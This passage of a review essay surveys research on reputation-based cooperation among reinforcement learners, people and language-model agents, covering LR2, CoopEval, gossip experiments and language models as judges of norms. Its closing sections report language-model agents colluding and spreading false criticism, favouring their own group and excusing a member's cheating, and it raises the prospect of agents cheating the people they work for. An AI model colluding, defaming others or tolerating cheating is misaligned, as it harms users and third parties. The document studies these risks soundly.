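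Even when half the population were fixed reciprocators, the learners cooperated with one another only 30% of the time. They cooperated more with introspection alone, but did not agree on how to use the labels. With 50% reciprocators and α = 0.6, cooperation reached 80%, and agents settled on norm 3 and action rule 5 about 75% of the time.

The paper calls this combination a stable equilibrium, but the result is weak evidence that the norm would last among selfish learners alone. Norm 3 is image scoring, under which selfish discriminators benefit from helping bad partners too. The fixed half of the population could not start doing so, and the introspective reward altered the learners' incentives.

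In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) studied cooperation without fixed reciprocators. Their method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), gives each agent one neural network for playing and another for rating its neighbours. The 400 agents are placed on a grid, and each plays with four neighbours. An agent's reputation is a running average of the ratings its neighbours give it, from 0 to 1. The rating network learns from how its ratings change the neighbours' later behaviour, and the agent loses some reward when its ratings differ from those of others. This penalty worked best when it was small.

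Reputation also enters the reward for playing:

$$r = \beta\, r_{\text{game}} + (1-\beta)\, P\, r_{\text{game}}$$

where P is the agent's reputation. Suppose β is 0.6. A cooperator with a reputation of 0.75 then keeps 90% of its game payoff, and a defector with a reputation of 0 keeps 60%. Among cooperators, who earn 1 per game, a defector that takes 1.3 keeps only 0.78, which is less than the cooperator's 0.9. The temptation to defect has disappeared before any partner responds to the reputation.

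Ren and colleagues also tested agents that could see reputations but whose rewards did not depend on them. The results below are cooperation rates. The benefit-to-cost ratios follow from treating each game as a pair of donations.

| Agents | Weak dilemma (ratio 11) | Strong dilemma (ratio about 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| See only neighbours' past actions | 0% | 0% |
| See learned reputations | 95% | 0% |
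| Also have reputation in their reward | 100% | 98% |

The 95% result is the best evidence here that learners can develop useful ratings without fixed reciprocators or a bonus for being well regarded, but it required a game in which cooperators gave up very little. Similarly, Q-learners with binary labels and random matching cooperated to some extent at a ratio of 10 and hardly at all at 5.

LR2 was fragile in other respects. In a slightly harsher game than the strong dilemma above, cooperation was 82% when all agents included reputation in their rewards, 35% when 10% of them did not, and zero when 30% did not. Cooperation also collapsed when agents had eight neighbours instead of four. A designer who controls every agent could impose this reward, but in an open system some agents would probably ignore it.

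In the same harsher game, learning to rate added surprisingly little, producing 82% cooperation compared with 80% under built-in image scoring, a simple fixed norm. Stern judging produced no cooperation, although it ranks above image scoring in evolutionary models. Neither the tests by Ren and colleagues nor the reduced cooperation that Smit and Santos found supports relying on stern judging alone, although Ren and colleagues cite Smit and Santos as evidence that it is effective in reinforcement learning.

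### Calculating what a reputation is worth

Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) object in *The Reciprocity Gradient* that LR2 assumes what it is meant to demonstrate, because its reward makes a high reputation valuable by design. They also found that, by default, the published code adds four times the agent's reputation to its payoff instead of using the formula above. Their method leaves the reward unchanged and helps the agent trace the consequences of its actions.

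They call the difficulty the influence attribution problem. A donation changes what the recipient reports about the donor, the report changes the donor's reputation, and the reputation changes how later partners treat it. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to detect this chain in noisy rewards that arrive much later. The reciprocity gradient calculates it instead. Let a be the agent's donation, σ the recipient's report about it, s the agent's resulting reputation and a′ the next donor's gift to the agent. Along the shortest chain, a slightly larger donation changes the agent's total reward by

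$$\frac{dR}{da} = -c + b\,\frac{\partial a'}{\partial s}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \sigma}\,\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial a}$$

The product of the three derivatives measures how much of a donation comes back through reputation. The agent should give more if b times this product exceeds c, the same kind of comparison that determines stability in the evolutionary models. The full method adds up all such chains, including those that run through several other agents. Because the agent cannot see how others make decisions, it first trains a model of each other agent on that agent's public actions and reports, then calculates the derivatives through those models.

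In the main test, a single learner faced one agent that always defected and another that was more generous when its own reputation and its partner's were high. To keep the second agent generous, the learner had to earn a good reputation and praise that agent. It reached 99% of the payoff available under full cooperation, while LR2 and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm ended up donating almost nothing. Limiting repeat meetings to rule out direct reciprocity reduced the learner's score to 79% and made its reports uninformative. Reputation alone therefore accounted for much, but not all, of the learner's success.

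The learner in these results was alone among agents with fixed strategies, and it sought the highest payoff, whether or not that meant cooperating. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against two opponents that used stern judging, it also learned to exploit partners in good standing. Lin and colleagues did not test whether several such learners would come to cooperate with one another, when each would have to model opponents that were also changing.

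## Experiments with people and with language-model agents

The learners in the simulations had to learn from rewards alone that a partner's record is useful. People already know this, and language models have learned it from human-written text. Experiments with people and language models test whether reputation and partner choice sustain cooperation among agents that already have some idea of what these are for.

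### People who can change partners or recognise one another

For *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (2011), Rand, Arbesman and Christakis recruited 785 people online and linked them in networks. In each round, a participant either paid 50 units per neighbour to give every neighbour 100, or gave nothing. Some groups kept the same network throughout, and others got a random new one every round. In the remaining groups, a computer picked 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round, showed one member of each pair the other's last move, and let that person make or cut the tie. Cooperation declined in every condition except the 30% one, where people left defectors and sought out cooperators. Cooperation in the simulated networks of Leung and colleagues also required ties to change quickly enough relative to strategies.

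McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2023) compared people with reinforcement learners in *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model of Reputation and Cooperation in Human Groups*. Both played Clean Up, a video game in which players collect apples that stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. Human groups cooperated well when players could recognise one another and track who had cleaned, but failed to organise when everyone was anonymous. The learners showed the same difference, and the model also predicted that groups would take turns at cleaning. However, the learners had a built-in motive to maintain a good reputation. As with LR2, the match is therefore evidence about how agents behave once they care about their reputation, but not about whether selfish learners would come to care.

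### Responding to a reputation and protecting one's own

A language-model agent reads a written description of the game and the record so far, and replies with a move. In most of the experiments below, the model is not trained on the game and stays the same throughout. These experiments can therefore test whether agents use reputations, but not whether they would discover the value of reputation by learning, which the Q-learners mostly failed to do.

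Language models respond to reputations, sometimes strongly. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had three older models play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted partners. Before the game, they told each model that a questionnaire had found its partner cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about it. Cooperation averaged about 59% with partners labelled cooperative and 33% with those labelled competitive. For all three models, the partner's behavior in the game mattered more than the label, as it did for people in an earlier experiment with the same design.

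The label explained far more of the variation in the models' behaviour (effect size 0.14 to 0.66) than in people's (0.016). Part of that gap may arise because repeated runs of one model differ less than people do, which makes any influence look larger by this measure.

For reputation to make a selfish agent cooperate with strangers, the agent must respond to other agents' records and also expect its own record to matter. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately in five small open-weight models that played single games against strangers. Models trained to reason step by step before answering cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and for ordinary chat models the gap was 37 points. But telling an agent that future opponents would see its move raised cooperation by only 12 points in the reasoning models and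 4 in the chat models. The agents never met those future opponents, so a weak response did not lower their payoffs.

Jung and colleagues also found that the reasoning models often defected because of the expected payoff they calculated for a single round. In games of 30 rounds against one partner, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt reminding the agent that the best move in one round may not bring the highest total. The gap between one reasoning model's cooperation with generous partners and with exploitative ones then grew from 53 to 80 points. A chat model given the same reminder did not improve. Because a single sentence in the prompt can change the results, it is risky to compare experiments that describe the game differently.

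### Why reputation helped less than repetition

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reputation with other ways to encourage cooperation in *CoopEval*. They used four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each of two sellers can gain by slightly undercutting the other. The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each had instructions to maximise its own points.

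In the repetition condition, agents kept the same partners and saw the last three rounds. In the reputation condition, they met random new partners every round and saw what those partners had done in their last three rounds. A more detailed version also showed the histories of the partners' earlier partners, and of those agents' partners. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. For comparison, agents could also delegate their move to a mediator or sign contracts that made payments depend on actions.

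| Condition | Average payoff (0 if all defect, 1 if all cooperate) |
|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 |
| Reputation with richer histories | 0.23 |
| Reputation | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

These figures are rescaled payoffs, not cooperation rates. In single games, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% in the public goods game.

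Reputation could in principle have supported cooperation. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2. Each action stays visible for three rounds, and an agent can expect to play 1.95 of them. Cooperating therefore raises an agent's expected total score if it makes each later partner more than about 26 percentage points likelier to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under the reputation conditions, though universal defection is also one.

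The agents did not reward one another for a good record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. The agents cited reciprocity as a reason under repetition but not under reputation, where 58% of decisions mentioned uncertainty about the other players. Models other than the Gemini agents also defected in 50% to 100% of first moves in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, so the first records that partners saw mostly showed defection. Because partners changed every round, a few defectors could then reduce cooperation across the whole group.

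Richer histories should have helped, because they let an agent distinguish a justified refusal from exploitation, as stern judging does. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories poorly, or that the written format was hard to use. Cooperation was indeed higher with shorter histories. It was also higher when another round was less likely, even though a good record is then less valuable and cooperation should have fallen. This suggests that the agents were not weighing future reputation carefully.

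The comparison between reputation and repetition covers only the original mix of models. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever model earned more, the average payoff under repetition rose to 0.99. They could not run that test for reputation.

### Gossip that sustained cooperation

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. Their agents played a donation game in which no pair met twice, which rules out direct reciprocity. After each donation decision, the recipient sent a public message about the donor in one of five tones expressing different degrees of approval or disapproval. Before deciding whom to help, all agents could read the accumulated messages and reflect on how to serve their own long-term interest.

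Without gossip, six of the eight models never donated, and the other two donated 8% and 36% of the time. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60% to 100%, and five models exceeded 90%. The lower results varied widely between the five runs of each experiment. The models that reasoned step by step cooperated when the prompt described an endless game and mostly defected when the game had a known last round, as theory predicts for selfish players. Some chat models kept cooperating in the finite game, so their cooperation is poor evidence that they understood the incentive. Although the prompt described the other game as endless, the reported scores imply that each agent made only four donation decisions in it.

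Several differences between the experiments could explain why reputation worked here and did little in *CoopEval*:

| | *CoopEval* | *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Four dilemmas, some with several steps of reasoning or three players | Mainly one-way donations |
| Information | Partners' recent actions | A verdict in words from each recipient |
| Future | 80% chance of another round | Endless game, later rewards discounted by 1% a round |
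| Population | Six models mixed | Results for one model at a time |

Zhu and colleagues tested two of these differences within their own game. Cooperation generally fell when they discounted later rewards more heavily. It also fell sharply when they replaced the messages with labels of 0 and 1 whose meaning the agents had to agree on, the same coordination problem that the Q-learners failed to solve. Telling the agents that 1 was good helped, but several models still cooperated less than with gossip. A sentence such as "this agent refused to help someone who had done nothing wrong" includes an interpretation that readers of a list of moves would have to work out themselves. Nobody has yet run the two designs with the same models and the same game, so it remains unknown how much of the gap is due to each difference.

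In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), language-model agents form reputations from their own dealings and from gossip, then use them to decide whom to stay connected to, and cooperation lasts. Zhu and colleagues object that this population included altruistic agents from the start. Those agents may have had the same effect as the fixed reciprocators had on the Q-learners.

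### Cooperation under invasion

Zhu and colleagues added at most two hostile agents to a population whose members could not copy them. Letting successful strategies spread is a harder test of cooperation. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran such a test in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, where the top-earning half of the agents survived each generation and advised newcomers on strategy. Over ten generations, cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o, according to the summary in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). The design could not rule out that new agents' strategies drifted in one direction regardless of earnings.

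Horibe, Itao and Toyokawa (2026), in *Emergence of Reputation-Based Cooperation in LLM Agents*, asked whether reputation-based cooperation can withstand free-riders as it evolves. Their agents saw traces of one another's behaviour and chose how much to donate. Each strategy was a written prompt, passed on and changed over generations. Resistance to invading free-riders varied more than tenfold across four models. How strictly agents excluded defectors predicted this resistance, but how generously they rewarded cooperators did not.

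The strategies that evolved resembled image scoring. Evolutionary theorists have identified a set of norms, the "leading eight", as especially good at sustaining cooperation, but following one of them did not predict resistance. Horibe and colleagues conclude that their agents failed to develop these more robust norms. Their result is consistent with both larger experiments. The gossiping agents helped a persistent defector less as reports accumulated, while the agents in *CoopEval* punished defectors but rewarded cooperators too little.

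### Language models as judges

If people or agents ask language models whom to trust, the models' judgments act as a social norm. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short scenarios in which one person (the donor) helps or refuses to help another (the recipient). Each scenario stated the recipient's reputation, and the model had to rate the donor as good or bad. Nearly all the models rated donors good for helping a good recipient and bad for refusing one. Most also rated donors good for helping a bad recipient, but they differed on whether refusing one was acceptable, which places them between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger versions tended to move towards simple standing.

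Many models can excuse a justified refusal when they are given the recipient's reputation. The agents in *CoopEval* had to reconstruct that reputation from nested histories, which may be why extra information did not help them.

Pires and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 people living under each norm, with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5. When everyone shared the same reputations, cooperation was about 96% under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Most models' norms would produce between 50% and 75% cooperation. The norm of Llama 3.3 70B, the only model close to stern judging, produced the most. But when people held private opinions that could conflict, cooperation under that norm fell almost to zero, while norms near image scoring held up better. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree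 about anyone who helps or refuses that recipient, so one disagreement leads to others.

Instructing the models to maximise cooperation moved them towards image scoring. With shared reputations, this shift would lower cooperation for a model that started near simple standing. Nearly all the models also judged donors differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested. A platform that relied on one model to rate its users would apply the same bias to all of them.

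### Conditions and risks for deployed agents

Tewolde points out in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that designers of multi-agent systems may not control the objectives of the agents that use them. Designers can still decide how agents identify themselves, who writes the records and what it costs to join.

Lasting identities matter because a record is useless if nobody can connect it to an agent. Chen (2026) showed this in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* by splitting agents into two arbitrarily named groups. After ten rounds of sharing points, agents favoured members of their own group. When Chen hid the group labels and gave the candidates new names, the favouritism disappeared on 14 of 15 OpenAI models. New names made little difference on most models when the labels stayed visible, because agents judged strangers by their group. Individual records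 can override this favouritism, since with labels hidden the 11 stronger models preferred a generous outsider to a stingy member of their own group, though the four smallest still favoured their own group.

A lasting identity deters defection only if an agent can't easily replace it. In *CoopEval*, agents treated partners without a history better than partners that had just cooperated, and far better than defectors. An agent that could register again for free would therefore gain by defecting and returning under a new name. Distrust of newcomers removes that gain, as when the simulated learners defected against every stranger. Chen's agents also distrusted newcomers. On 11 of 15 models, they gave an established group member about 9 points out of 10 and an agent that had just joined about 1. This distrust also harms honest newcomers. An entry fee or deposit could make new names costly without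 requiring every agent to mistreat strangers, though none of these experiments tested one.

Records also have to be truthful. Zhu and colleagues added two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the regular agents compared the gossip with their own experience and earned more than the colluders. Only agents that have dealt with the accused or the accuser can make this comparison, and it did not work with every model. Zhu and colleagues also warn that public gossip can spread defamation and lead to unfair exclusion.

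Even an honest reputation system can support harmful cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues name collusion as a risk of the mechanisms they tested, and Dafoe and colleagues had earlier warned about cartels. Chen's results suggest how such groups could form among language-model agents. Agents copied the behaviour they saw, whether that was sharing equally or favouring their own group. GPT-6 Astra split points evenly in almost every live game, but gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other after reading a scripted history in which each group favoured itself. Claude Opus 5.5 gave its own group only 0.8 points more after reading such a history. An agent that treats groups equally in one population may therefore not do so in another.

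Agents may also come to tolerate misconduct that their group accepts. In another of Chen's tests, agents read that a member of their group had been caught cheating, and with 14 of 15 models, nearly all of them gave up a point to publicly disavow the cheater. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share that did so fell by 56 to 81 percentage points on three models. The test doesn't show whether agents would copy the cheating, because they had no opportunity to cheat. If they did copy it, a reputation system that records only how agents treat one another could miss it, because agents may cooperate among themselves while cheating the people they work for.
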